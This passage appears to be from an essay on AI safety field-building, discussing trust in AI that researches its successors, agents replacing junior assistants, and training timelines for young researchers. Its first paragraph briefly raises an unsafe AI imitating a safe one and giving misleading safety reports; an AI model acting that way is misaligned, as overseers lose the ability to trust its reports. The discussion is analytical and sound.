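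Trust becomes more important too, because Muehlhauser's concern about careless or disloyal researchers also applies to an AI that researches its successors. The danger is small when the work is a formal proof, since a simple program can check every step no matter who or what wrote it. But most work on today's neural networks doesn't consist of proofs. If an AI designs an experiment and reports that a new model is safe, people have to judge the evidence themselves, and the institute warned as early as 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one.

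AI agents also change the old argument about geniuses and assistants. Shulman's four geniuses needed 200 passable assistants, which a charity with $500,000 a year could not have afforded. Agents can now fill most of those positions, which makes people who can direct them more valuable and additional human assistants less valuable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a shift in this direction, with organisations wanting more senior people and probably needing fewer junior ones. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects that agents will soon take over even the job of managing other agents from newcomers who lack some minimum knowledge of AI safety.

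There is also less time to train people. If high school students still need the five to ten years of study that a reader estimated in 2012, one who starts in 2026 will be ready between 2031 and 2036. If AI systems can do most of the research by then, the case for a programme for gifted teenagers will have to rest on the judgement and character of the people it produces, which are much harder to test for than mathematical ability.
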